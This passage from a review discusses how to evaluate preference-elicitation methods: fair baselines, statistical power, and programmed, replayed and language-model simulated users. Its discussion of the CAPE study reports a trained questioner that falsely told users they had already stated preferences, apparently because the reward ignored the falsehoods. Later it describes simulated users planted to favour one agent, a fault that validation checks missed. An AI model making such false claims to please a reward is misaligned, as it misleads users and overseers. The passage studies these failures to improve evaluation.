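Data from other people can make an even bigger difference. In the CAPE study, a small language model that was only prompted to ask informative questions scored between 18 and 31 on the rescaled PrefAlign measure, depending on the subject. The average profile scored between 72 and 82 without any questions. But CAPE, the reinforcement-learning method and the average profile all used complete profiles of earlier users, and the prompted model did not, so its low scores don't show that its questions were bad. A fairer test of its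 questions would feed the answers to CAPE's predictor.

When researchers can't give every method the same data, they can at least measure how much data one method needs to outperform another. To get the survey sizes in the table, Arcanjo and colleagues drew random surveys of increasing size, built a prior from each, and found the size at which the survey's prior outperformed the language model's. They repeated this ten times for each size up to 50 people. The estimates are still rough; for beer, the 95% interval for the 65-person figure runs from 19 to 432 people.

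A prior can match one built from a survey of several people and still be no better than a blank prior. On the Chinese car data, the language model's prior had a log-loss of 1.15, slightly worse than the blank prior's 1.10, although the difference wasn't significant. It matched a prior built from a survey of about six people because priors built from so few people were badly overconfident.

### Budgets, tuning and instructions

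Giving every method the same number of questions or minutes is a good start, but the result may depend on the number chosen. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, the polyhedral policy was best or joint best in every simulated condition with few questions. That is useful to someone designing a short survey, but a long survey needs a separate test. Plotting each method's accuracy against time shows how the methods compare at both lengths.

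Comparing how many questions methods need to reach the same score doesn't control for their priors. The CAPE paper estimates that reinforcement learning needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times as many questions to match CAPE. The largest ratios come from the social and common-sense problems, where reinforcement learning with 15 questions couldn't match CAPE with one. But on those problems the average profile, which needs no questions, also beat reinforcement learning with five. Much of CAPE's apparent efficiency there probably comes from its prior.

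Researchers usually know their own method best and may spend more time improving it. Even without favouritism, trying several versions and reporting the best inflates the score. If five versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the best will look about 3.5 points better than it is. Similarly, in 75% of Lowell and colleagues' text-classification settings, at least one rule for selecting data beat random selection, but the winning rule varied. A practitioner who had to pick one rule in advance would have beaten random selection less often.

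The remedy is to give each method a similar amount of tuning, on people who aren't in the test. Arcanjo and colleagues chose the spread of their prior using 100 Swiss travellers outside the test group, then kept it the same for all seven datasets. AutoElicit still beat their method by 7 points on the Swiss test, so this tuning doesn't seem to have biased the comparison much. They ran AutoElicit's original code but had to write new instructions for it, because its designers intended it for other kinds of prediction. The code also doesn't prompt the language model for general preferences for one option over another, such as driving over walking, which may partly explain AutoElicit's poor performance on the London trips.

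Small technical choices can affect results as much as deliberate tuning. Lowell and colleagues largely copied the set-up of an earlier study but at first got very different results. Much of the difference came from using a different set of pretrained word embeddings, which represent words as numbers.

Instructions, whether for people or language models, should also be comparable across methods. GATE participants who wrote a paragraph had to think of every relevant subject themselves, while GPT-4's questions could remind other participants of their hobbies. Giving the paragraph writers a list of common topics would help separate the effect of reminders from that of conversation. All groups should also get the same explanation of what the system will do with their answers, since people may mention different things if they know it will pick articles for them.

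Giving different language models the same instructions doesn't always make a comparison fair. Arcanjo and colleagues gave the same instructions to eight models, and most were similarly accurate. But the answers from one older model, Gemma-3-12B, included implausibly large sums of money, and its log-loss was worse than the blank prior's on two of the three datasets. If a baseline uses a different model from the main method, researchers should check that the baseline's instructions work for that model.

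### How many people does a comparison need?

In Arcanjo and colleagues' design, each dataset has 100 people with three held-out choices in each of five orderings, which gives 1,500 predictions at each stage. These predictions aren't independent, because each person contributes 15 of them and the same choice can be held out in more than one ordering. The researchers therefore averaged each person's results into one score and compared the 100 scores. The person is the right unit of analysis because the aim is to know how a method would do with new people.

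To see how much this matters, suppose 30 people each judge 16 articles, and let ρ be the correlation between a predictor's success on any two articles for the same person. The 480 judgements then carry as much information about average accuracy as this many independent ones:

480 / (1 + 15ρ)

At ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is only 192, so the margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as one calculated with 480.

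In a *between-person* design, each method gets its own group of people. Let d be the true difference between two methods, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people. With 30 per group, d has to be about 0.72. Detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 per group. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, these are differences of about 9 and 4 points. The groups of roughly 20 to 30 in Li and colleagues' experiments could therefore easily have missed a useful improvement, and a non-significant result from groups of that size is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

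A *within-person* design, in which everyone tries both methods, needs far fewer participants because it removes much of the variation between people. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 88 participants in total instead of 350.

The danger is that the first method affects how people answer the second, which is called carry-over. Answering the first method's questions may help Pat work out what she likes and so give better answers to the second, or it may tire her. Randomising the order helps but doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose method A's questions raise method B's accuracy by 4 points when B comes second, while B has no effect on A. If half the participants start with each method, B's average accuracy is still inflated by 2 points. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the results from the method each person tried first, but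 that is a between-person comparison again, with half the participants in each group.

Carry-over isn't a problem when researchers compare predictors or priors on the same recorded answers, because each person answers only once. A study that crosses policies with predictors can therefore detect smaller differences between predictors than between policies. If it finds a significant effect of the predictor but not of the policy, that may only be because it had more power to detect the first.

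Testing many differences also raises the risk of a false positive. With 14 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 51%. Arcanjo and colleagues made 14 comparisons per dataset and used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/14, the next below 0.05/13, and so on.

### A reporting checklist

- The no-questions baseline and the final score for every method, with random guessing for reference.
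- Results for each question policy, and for random questions, with at least one shared predictor.
- The facts each method had about the person, and how many other people's data it used.
- Accuracy at several budgets, measured in human time as well as questions.
- How many versions of each method the researchers tried, and whose data they used to choose between them.
- The full instructions given to participants and language models, including the exact model versions.
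- The number of people per method, the order in which they tried the methods, and confidence intervals that treat the person as the unit of analysis.
- The number of comparisons made, and which of them the researchers had planned in advance.

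## What do programmed users and recorded choices assume about people?

Testing elicitation methods on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. A *programmed user* is a simulated user with a known utility function. It answers each question by a fixed rule, usually with some random error. A *replayed user* returns choices that a real person made earlier. Both are older than users simulated by language models, and both depend on assumptions about how people choose.

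### A benchmark run with a programmed user

In one experiment, for example, Vendrov and colleagues describe 5,000 imaginary items by ten random numbers each and draw a simulated user's ten weights at random. The elicitation method, which has no access to the weights, picks two items for the user to compare. The program calculates both items' utilities, uses the logistic choice rule to turn them into a probability, and draws the answer at random with that probability. The method then updates its estimate of the weights and selects an item to recommend. Because the researchers know the weights, they can find the user's best item and calculate the exact regret. After ten questions, the process starts again with a new user.

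With programmed users, researchers can also test every method on exactly the same people, and others can repeat the test from the code. Researchers can simulate as many users as they need. De Peuter and colleagues ran 300 simulations of a designer working on a car's crash structure, and recruiting 300 such designers would have been difficult.

The researcher's choice of where utilities come from can affect the results. Vendrov and colleagues compared a simple sampling rule with a method that searches among imaginary items and then substitutes real ones. With random weights, the search method needed five questions to remove about 90% of the initial regret, while the sampling rule needed seven. For films, they estimated users' weights from real ratings, and the sampling rule needed five questions while the search method needed six. The number of items also changed, and the random-weight experiment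 had only 20 trials, so the source of the weights may not fully explain the difference.

### When the learner assumes the user's own choice rule

In those experiments, users followed the logistic rule, as the learner assumed. De Peuter and colleagues went further in their simulated design tasks, using the same model to generate the designers' answers and to learn from them. Regret fell quickly, and the recommendations were good after about ten questions. This is a useful check that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it's weak evidence about real designers.

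The problem is worse when researchers compare two learners and only one assumes the right rule. Suppose a news service has two descriptions of Pat, one true and one false, and considers them equally likely. It asks her six questions. On five of them, she prefers one article by 0.5 units of utility according to the true description, and the other article by the same amount according to the false one. On the sixth question, the difference is 4 units instead of 0.5.

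One learner assumes the logistic rule with b = 1. To this learner, an answer to a close question changes the odds by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.6, and an answer to the lopsided question changes them by exp(4), or 55. The other learner assumes that Pat makes a mistake 10% of the time on any question, so every answer changes its odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Their final odds in favor of the true description depend on where Pat slips:

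| Pat's answers | Logistic learner | Constant-error learner |
|---|---|---|
| All five close questions right, lopsided one wrong | 0.2 to 1 | 6,561 to 1 |
| Two close questions right, three wrong, lopsided one right | 33 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A programmed user with a constant 10% error rate is 35 times as likely as a logistic user to answer only the question with one clearly better option wrong. The logistic user is 28 times as likely as the constant-error user to get that question right and three of the close ones wrong. A learner has an advantage when it assumes the same error rule that the researcher programmed into the user.

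In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) programmed users who answered 10% of questions wrongly. Each method had to find the user's favorite among 1,000 options, where utility was a weighted average of three to six criteria. The comparison included a Bayesian method that allows for mistakes and minimax regret, a common method that takes every answer as correct and discards any weights that contradict one.

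The researchers' own method draws thousands of possible sets of weights at random and counts how many of the user's answers each set contradicts. It keeps the sets within two contradictions of the lowest count, and stops when all the remaining sets favor the same option. The researchers tried a fast and a slow way of choosing the method's questions.

| | Favorite found (3 criteria) | Questions | Favorite found (6 criteria) | Questions |
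|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 60% | 5 | 28% | 17 |
| Bayesian | 97% | 12 | 100% | 36 |
| Mistake counting, fast | 100% | 11 | 100% | 36 |
| Mistake counting, slow | 100% | 12 | 100% | 28 |

Minimax regret's failure probably isn't specific to this choice rule, since a mistaken answer from any user can rule out the true weights. With six criteria, the method needed about 17 questions, and the chance of answering all 17 without a mistake is only 17%.

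The success of mistake counting is harder to interpret. If users make mistakes at a constant rate below 50%, the weights that contradict the fewest answers always fit best, so these users suit the method. Logistic users make mistakes mostly when the options are close in value, so a method that counts all mistakes equally would lose information. The programmed users also answered the 36th question as reliably as the first, which real people might not.

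### Other choice rules to program

Researchers can reduce this bias by testing every method on several kinds of user, including at least one that chooses by a rule none of the methods assumes.

The simplest variation is to test several *constant error rates*. The fast version of mistake counting found the favorite in every run with error rates up to 15%, in 94% of runs at 20%, and in 88% at 25%. Testing a range of rates is more informative than a single test at 10%, because nobody knows in advance how often real users will make mistakes.

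The researcher programs *indifference* by setting a threshold. When two utilities differ by less than the threshold, the user reports a tie, or picks at random if the answer format has no tie option. Policies that tend to ask about close pairs will get these answers most often.

*Inattention* can mean that the user sometimes clicks without reading. If this happens with probability m, the probability of choosing A over B becomes

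(1 − m) · P(A over B) + m/2

where P(A over B) comes from the logistic rule. At m = 0.2, the user picks the better option at most 90% of the time, however much better it is. Another kind of inattentive user reads the options but compares them only on the few attributes that vary most among them. De Peuter and colleagues tested a version of this rule on four sets of human choices, and it predicted none of them better than the ordinary logistic rule. A plausible story about people isn't enough to make a programmed user realistic.

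To simulate *order effects*, the researcher can add a constant to the utility of whichever option appears first. With b = 1 and a constant of 0.4, a user who likes two options equally picks the first one 60% of the time. Showing the options in random order stops this bias from favoring either one on average. The bias matters more if a method always shows its leading option first. For example, once mistake counting has a single leading option, the user compares it with one challenger after another, so always showing the leader first would help it stay ahead.

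Finally, the user's choice can *depend on the other options shown*. One way to program this is to let the weight on each attribute change with its average across the menu. Suppose a hotel's utility is its rating minus w times its price in hundreds of dollars. Hotel A has a rating of 8 and costs $300, and hotel B has a rating of 6 and costs $150. With w = 1, A wins 5 to 4.5. Adding a $600 hotel to the menu raises the average price from $225 to $350, which makes the user more price-conscious and raises w to 1.5. B now wins 3.75 to 3.5, though neither hotel has changed. A learner with fixed weights can't represent this user.

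### B-Pref and its imperfect teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around imperfect programmed users. It tests preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a reward function from someone's choices between short clips of its behavior, then practices to earn more of that reward. The simulated robots' tasks include walking on two or four legs and pressing a button. Each task has a known, true reward function, which a program called a teacher uses to choose between clips. On the walking tasks, a robot's score is the true reward it earns divided by the amount earned by a robot trained directly on that reward.

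| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Follows the logistic rule with b = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little reward |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

Each imperfect teacher differs from Oracle in only one way, so a change in the score has a single cause. Myopic, for example, gives each step in a clip 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

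Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, and found that PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc, whose wrong answers lowered scores. On the four-legged task, Skip and Equal gave better results than Oracle, perhaps because Oracle has to name a winner when two clips are almost equally good. The researchers don't report that any teacher reversed the ranking of the two methods.

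PEBBLE and PrefPPO both assume the logistic rule that Stoc uses, but they still had trouble with Stoc. A learner that assumes the right rule has an advantage over learners that don't, but it can't recover information lost to noise. B-Pref's main comparison can't measure this advantage because both of its learners make the same assumption.

The benchmark also compared ways of choosing which pairs to ask about for PEBBLE on the four-legged task. Asking about the pairs the learner was least certain of worked better than asking about random pairs, but asking about the most varied set of pairs did not. Equal reported more ties when asked about uncertain pairs, but choosing those pairs still worked better.

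### Mistakes that depend on the question

Later researchers reused these teachers. *RIME* (2024), a learning method designed to cope with wrong answers, was tested with Oracle, Equal and Mistake. Mistake is equally likely to get any question wrong, but *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) argues that people make more errors when two clips look alike or differ only in a small, easily missed detail.

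Researchers programmed teachers whose errors depend on the content of the clips, and made 10% to 40% of the answers wrong. *RIME* did much worse with some of these teachers, and learning methods with no protection against wrong answers beat it in most settings. The researchers had chosen *RIME* as the leading method for filtering out evenly spread errors, so this is good evidence that a ranking can depend on which questions users get wrong as well as how many. A likely reason is that a random error is easier to detect because it conflicts with the user's answers about similar clips, while errors across a whole category of questions agree with each other. There were exceptions, such as two-legged walking, where *RIME* handled errors linked to the force in the robot's joints better than evenly spread ones.

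One of the new rules is an unlikely model of people. It reverses the answer for every pair of clips that the learner currently rates most similarly, whereas people who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time. People also can't see the learner's estimates. Because the reversals depend on those estimates, the simulated users would make different mistakes with different learning methods, even on the same questions.

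### A comparison with a human crowd

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared an error-free programmed user with people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the most common answer counted as the crowd's choice. Each score below is the robot's reward as a share of the reward earned by a robot trained on the true reward.

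| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from crowd and program, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after first round, crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after first round, program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score after last round, crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Score after last round, program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd's answers led to better results at the start. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because the crowd sometimes called a tie, which the program never did. In the rounds between the first and last, the two sets of robots performed almost identically. The crowd and the program didn't have to agree on individual answers for the robots to perform similarly, since running had the lowest agreement in the first round but only a small difference in scores.

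After the last round, the robots trained on the crowd's answers fell behind those trained on the program's answers. The researchers suggest that people struggle to guide a robot whose behavior is already close to the target. But the robots are scored with the same reward function that produces the program's answers, which favors the program. People may instead have had a different idea of good walking. In one example, a robot trained on the crowd's answers ran rather than walked, with both feet off the ground at once.

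Metcalf and colleagues conclude that programmed users are good enough for developing methods, at least until the final stage of training. But they tested only one learning method, so we can't tell from their results whether several methods would rank in the same order with people as with programmed users. Combining 50 people's answers also removes many individual slips, but a service that wants to learn one person's preferences has only that person's answers.

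### Replaying recorded choices

With a replayed user, the researcher doesn't have to invent a choice rule, because the answers and any mistakes in them came from a person. De Peuter and colleagues used records from 75 people who had each judged between 530 and 1,060 sets of three rental properties. At each of 25 steps, the learner picked the recorded question with the highest expected information and updated its estimates from the person's answer. The researchers then tested how well it predicted the person's remaining choices. Learners that allowed for context effects predicted significantly better than one using the logistic rule at every step after the start.

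In this design, each learner is tested on the questions it didn't ask, so a learner that asks all the hard questions gets an easier test. Suppose it predicts the answers to 25 hard questions with 50% accuracy and all the others with 75%. Removing the hard questions raises its accuracy from 73.8% to 75% if the record has 530 questions, but from 59% to 75% if the record has 40. Setting aside the same test choices for every method, as Arcanjo and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

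More basically, a replayed user can answer only the questions the real person was asked, so it can't be used to test methods that write their own questions. Even a method with a fixed list of questions may be hard to test. Handa and colleagues' system can choose from 990 comparisons of imaginary articles. If Pat had answered 30 of them, the recorded answers would usually not include the comparison the system selected next. The researcher could substitute the closest recorded question, but would then be testing a different policy for choosing questions.

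Short records also make policies look alike. If a record has 30 questions and each policy may ask 25, any two policies will share at least 20 of them. A good policy may then show little advantage over random selection, even if it would do much better with a free choice of questions.

Cutting a recorded menu down to make new questions assumes that context effects don't exist. Suppose Pat once chose London with coffee from a menu that also offered Paris and London without coffee. She might not choose London with coffee over Paris if those were the only two trips, because the inferior London trip may have made the better one more attractive. We also can't tell from her recorded choice how she would respond to a trip to Rome that was never on the menu.

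Replaying recorded answers in a new order also assumes that earlier questions didn't affect later answers. If a method repeats a question, the replay can only return the same answer, so the researcher can't measure how consistent the person is unless the original survey asked some questions twice.

Researchers can fill these gaps by fitting a utility function to the records and having a program answer from it. Vendrov and colleagues did this with film ratings and with book ratings from Goodreads. The programmed users have tastes based on real people's and can compare any two items in the catalog. But every new answer comes from the fitted function and the logistic rule, so the test leaves out any habits of choice that these can't represent.

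## Can language models stand in for people in elicitation benchmarks?

A language-model user is a language model instructed to reply as a described person would. It can answer open-ended questions, such as what that person likes to read on a Sunday morning. A programmed user can't answer such questions, and a replayed user can only return choices that someone has already made. However, it is hard to know whether an elicitation method that does well with a language-model user would also do well with people.

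### How researchers build a language-model user

Researchers start with a profile. *PrefDisco* uses 100 invented people, each with an age, a job, hobbies and personality traits. For each problem, the person also gets a list of preferences about the answer, each with a level from 1 to 5 and a weight. One of these people is a 70-year-old in Hanoi who designs traditional flower arrangements. For a math puzzle about students at a party, her profile lists 23 preferences, including step-by-step structure and analogies with growing plants, both at the highest level.

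Researchers also decide how freely the model should answer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, the paper that introduced CAPE, instructs the model to act as a passive user. The model answers in a sentence or two if a question matches a listed preference, and otherwise replies that it has no strong preference. It must not explain its reasons or volunteer anything. A cooperative version adds a sentence or two of detail to each reply.

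Some benchmarks use a language model as a judge. For each preference, the CAPE judge receives the level in the profile and the assistant's final answer, and scores the match from 0 to 5. A thorough answer gets a low score if the profile calls for a short one. In other benchmarks, the simulated user labels test items and the researcher scores the predictions against those labels as if a person had provided them, so no judge is needed.

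### Why use one?

Language models are attractive as simulated users mainly because they can answer any question in any format, including questions a method has just generated. A researcher can also test twenty methods on the same simulated user without tiring it, and clear the conversation after each one so that earlier methods can't affect later answers.

Simulating people with a language model is also cheap. Li and colleagues paid their participants an average of $12 an hour, so five minutes of questioning cost about a dollar per person. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found that simulating a customer talking to an AI agent cost less than two cents per conversation with one of the more reliable models.

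Simulated users are especially useful for narrowing down a long list of options. Before their GATE experiments, Li and colleagues used them to compare three ways of choosing news articles for people to label. The three did about equally well, and the researchers used one of them in the experiment with people. Choosing the wrong one would have made the baseline slightly weaker, which is much less serious than reporting the wrong elicitation method as the best.

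### Sounding human, keeping to the profile and ranking methods correctly

Researchers can judge a simulated user by at least three standards. The first is whether it sounds human, with short messages and occasional irritation. The second is whether its answers match the preferences the researcher gave it. The third is whether the elicitation methods that score best with it also score best with people.

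A benchmark for comparing methods needs the correct ranking most of all. Suppose three methods have the following accuracy with people and with two simulated users:

| | People | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77% | 88% | 76% |
| Open questions | 74% | 86% | 82% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 72% | 84% | 73% |

Simulator 1 overstates every method's accuracy by 11 or 12 points but ranks the methods correctly. Simulator 2 is much closer on average, but it ranks the wrong method first because it answers open questions with long, thoughtful replies that few people would bother to type. Simulator 2 might also sound more human and never contradict its profile.

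However, ranking these three methods correctly is only weak evidence that the simulator can evaluate a fourth. If the new method asks people to rank ten items, we would want to know whether the simulator ranks items as people do. The other two standards can show why a simulator ranks methods correctly and when it might stop doing so. They matter even more if researchers train a method on the simulator, because the method can learn to exploit any unrealistic behavior.

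Which simulator is best can depend on the standard used to judge it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on things like web apps and games. A simulator from *SimulatorArena*, a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues, came closest to a reference ranking of the agents. But one that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had built from detailed user profiles was better at reproducing people's general behavior and preserving each person's goals.

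### Tests with elicitation methods

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared rankings of elicitation methods obtained with simulated and real users. GPT-4 played readers described by a short biography, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and likes to travel. For the moral questions about stealing bread, the profile named an ethical theory, such as Kant's, and for email addresses, it gave the exact pattern a valid address had to match. GPT-4 answered up to five questions from each method as briefly as possible.

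The methods that did better with simulated users generally also did better with people for news articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgments. Li and colleagues suggest that a single profile may not capture the subtleties of people's moral reasoning. That seems plausible, since few people consistently apply one theory to decide when stealing bread is acceptable.

The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence. Only three of the methods asked questions about email addresses, so a random ranking of them would have a one in six chance of matching the ranking from people. The comparison also counted questions instead of minutes, because GPT-4's answering time doesn't indicate how long a person would take. Methods were therefore not penalized for asking questions that take people longer to answer. Newer models may also do better or worse than GPT-4.

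CAPE reports a more worrying problem from training a language model to question a cooperative simulated user. In its example, the user was an instrument maker who wanted a psychiatric case explained by grouping the symptoms into recognizable patterns, at a pace he could control. The trained model began all five of its questions by falsely claiming that he had already mentioned some preference, such as a liking for auditory repetition. The simulated user never objected, and the model never discovered either of his real preferences.

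A person would probably have said "I never told you that", and might have stopped answering. But the training reward depended only on how well the final answer suited the profile, so it didn't directly penalize the false claims. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes these claims as systematic but doesn't report how often they occurred. The paper's main results come from passive users, whose minimal answers make this problem less likely. Still, a passive user may also leave false statements uncorrected if its instructions don't tell it to correct them.

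The same paper states that PrefDisco's human evaluation validated the preferences, the simulated users and the judge. The annotation study in *PrefDisco*'s appendix is narrower. Three computer science graduate students looked at 20 problems, each with ten attributes that a language model had selected as relevant and ten that it had rejected, and said whether each attribute mattered for personalizing the answer. This task can't show whether people with the same preferences would reply as the simulated users do or agree with the judge's scores.

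The support is modest even on relevance. The students agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper also reports that the students matched their own majority vote 61.5% of the time on average, which is impossible. When three people answer yes or no, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't be below 67%. Perhaps 61.5% is how often the language model's selection matched the students' majority. If so, it isn't much better than the 50% we would expect from selecting attributes at random.

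### Comparisons with real people in customer service

Larger comparisons exist for AI agents that carry out tasks. Several use τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order, while following company policy. Applying the results to elicitation is an inference, because the customers have fixed goals and the benchmark scores whether the agent completed the task, not whether it learned what someone prefers. But both kinds of test rely on a language model to reveal information about a person in conversation.

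Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, then ran the same tasks with the same agent and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the older models in the test.

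| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changed approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers found these features by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate. The people were also playing a role, and someone whose flight had really been canceled might be less patient. But simulators tended to cooperate when the agent made mistakes, while people were more likely to complain.

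The researchers combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better stand-ins. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.1. When the researchers used their findings to write more realistic instructions for GPT-5-mini, its score on 50 tasks fell from 71 to 65, because some of its behaviors became more like people's and others became less so.

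Simulators were also too generous when rating the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by an average of 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. For elicitation, this is a reason not to substitute a simulated user's satisfaction for a person's, particularly since people can also miss faulty recommendations when they give ratings.

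### The choice of simulator changes the score

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on shopping tasks was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. That 9-point gap is larger than many of the differences between elicitation methods that researchers want to measure.

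They also gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across six levels of task difficulty, simulated success rates differed from the real rates by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among adults under 35, the average difference was 19 points for Indian participants and 13 for speakers of Standard American English.

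Part of this error may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted them by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five simulated runs. Some tasks probably had no successes by chance, and would have had a few if the researchers had run them again. This helps explain why people succeeded in 31% of the tasks that had a simulated success rate of zero. But it doesn't explain the difference between the dialect groups, since both groups drew from the same tasks.

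If the same pattern holds for elicitation, a method could do well with simulated users but serve some groups of people badly. A benchmark therefore needs separate human results for people who write differently, even if its simulated users have varied names, jobs and nationalities.

Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulated customers on 375 tasks, again with the same agent throughout. The agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%. They checked only whether the simulated customers followed their instructions and, unlike in the two previous studies, didn't compare them with people. The most common failure was giving information before the agent had asked for it, which the instructions prohibited. One simulated customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

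Early disclosure barely affected whether the agent succeeded, but in successful conversations the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions on average and made about one fewer tool call. This difference could look minor in customer service, but it would spoil the measurement in an elicitation benchmark, which is supposed to show which questions a method needs to ask. If Pat's simulated stand-in mentions tennis, science and her dislike of finance in its first reply, a poor question policy will look almost as good as an excellent one.

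These studies show that simulators can give inaccurate measurements of an agent's performance, but not that they rank agents incorrectly, because each study's main comparison tested only one agent with different users. Some evidence favors simulators. According to Zhou, Sun and colleagues, *SimulatorArena* found that giving simulated users detailed profiles made their results correlate better with human evaluations.

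### Can existing checks detect a biased simulator?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the checks researchers use to decide whether a simulator is good enough. They built simulated users from records of real sessions, then introduced ten kinds of fault, one at a time. For example, they changed the user's goal, ended the session early, or instructed the user to accept broken work. They counted a fault as detected if the check's score reliably fell.

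Sets of checks adapted from three earlier studies, including *SimulatorArena*, detected five or six of the ten faults. No set detected a simulated user instructed to favor one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback, though this favoritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. The combined scores from these checks were higher for simulated users that accepted broken work than for unmodified ones.

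A likely reason is that favoritism needn't make any single conversation look odd, because some people are friendly and forgive mistakes. The bias appears only when we compare how the same user treats different agents. A simulated user in an elicitation benchmark could similarly give fuller answers to one method's questions than to another's, and each transcript would still look normal.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* introduces a set of checks that detected all ten planted faults. The checks would probably work less well on other faults, because the same researchers designed both the faults and the checks. But planting faults is a good way to test any validation procedure.

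### Why elicitation is a harder case

Unlike a person asking for a refund, someone answering questions about their tastes may not know what they want. This makes simulated users unrealistic when their profiles are full of explicit preferences. If a method asks the Hanoi flower designer how much she wants gardening analogies on a scale from 1 to 5, the language model can copy the 5 from her profile, whereas a real person might never have thought about it. Simulation will therefore tend to overstate how well direct questions work compared with methods that show people examples and infer what they like.

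A related problem is that the passive user gives a clear answer only when a question matches something in its profile. Otherwise it gives its standard reply, that it has no strong preference, and the method learns little. The score therefore partly measures how well a method guesses what the benchmark's designers put in the profile. A method trained on profiles from the same source has an advantage in guessing that it may not have with people.

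Researchers could reduce both problems by basing each profile on a real person's own words and using that person's later choices as the test. The simulated user would then have to answer from incomplete information, and copying its profile wouldn't guarantee a good score. Such profiles can introduce their own errors. One fault that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted turned a person's dissatisfaction with one agent into a permanent trait, which made the simulated user critical of every agent.

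Using the same language model in several roles is another risk. In the 2023 persona experiments, GPT-4 asked the questions, answered them and predicted the answers to the test items. The surgeon's biography doesn't include whether she likes articles about cooking, so GPT-4 has to guess her answer when a test article is about food. As the predictor, GPT-4 may make the same guess. Its prediction would then be correct even if no question had revealed the preference and no real surgeon shared it.

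To measure this effect, researchers can cross the models that ask questions with the models that answer them. The accuracies might look like this:

| | User from family A | User from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner from family A | 80% | 74% |
| Questioner from family B | 75% | 79% |

Each questioner leads by 5 points with users from its own family, but both average 77%. A benchmark with users from only one family would have ranked that family's questioner higher. The strongest evidence for such an effect in the studies above is weak. Seshadri and colleagues note that when GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, results were slightly better and varied less than with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, but success differed by less than one percentage point, well within the variation between runs.

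Simulated users may also be too alike. If every surgeon in the test likes medical news and every accountant likes finance, a predictor can do well by relying on stereotypes, and questions will seem to add little. The benchmark would miss people who don't fit the stereotype, such as an accountant who hates reading about finance, and they are the main reason to ask questions.

Too little variety also makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose one language model simulates 1,000 users who each try two methods, and the difference in accuracy between the methods has a standard deviation of 12 points across users. The standard error is then only 0.4 points. But if switching to another model typically changes the average difference by about 3 points, the real uncertainty is at least that large, however many user profiles the researchers write. Averaging over five models would reduce the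 uncertainty from the choice of model to about 1.3 points, but wouldn't remove a bias that all five share.

### How to validate a simulated user

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. The report should state whether the agents' ranking stayed the same with people. This approach could also be used to compare elicitation methods.

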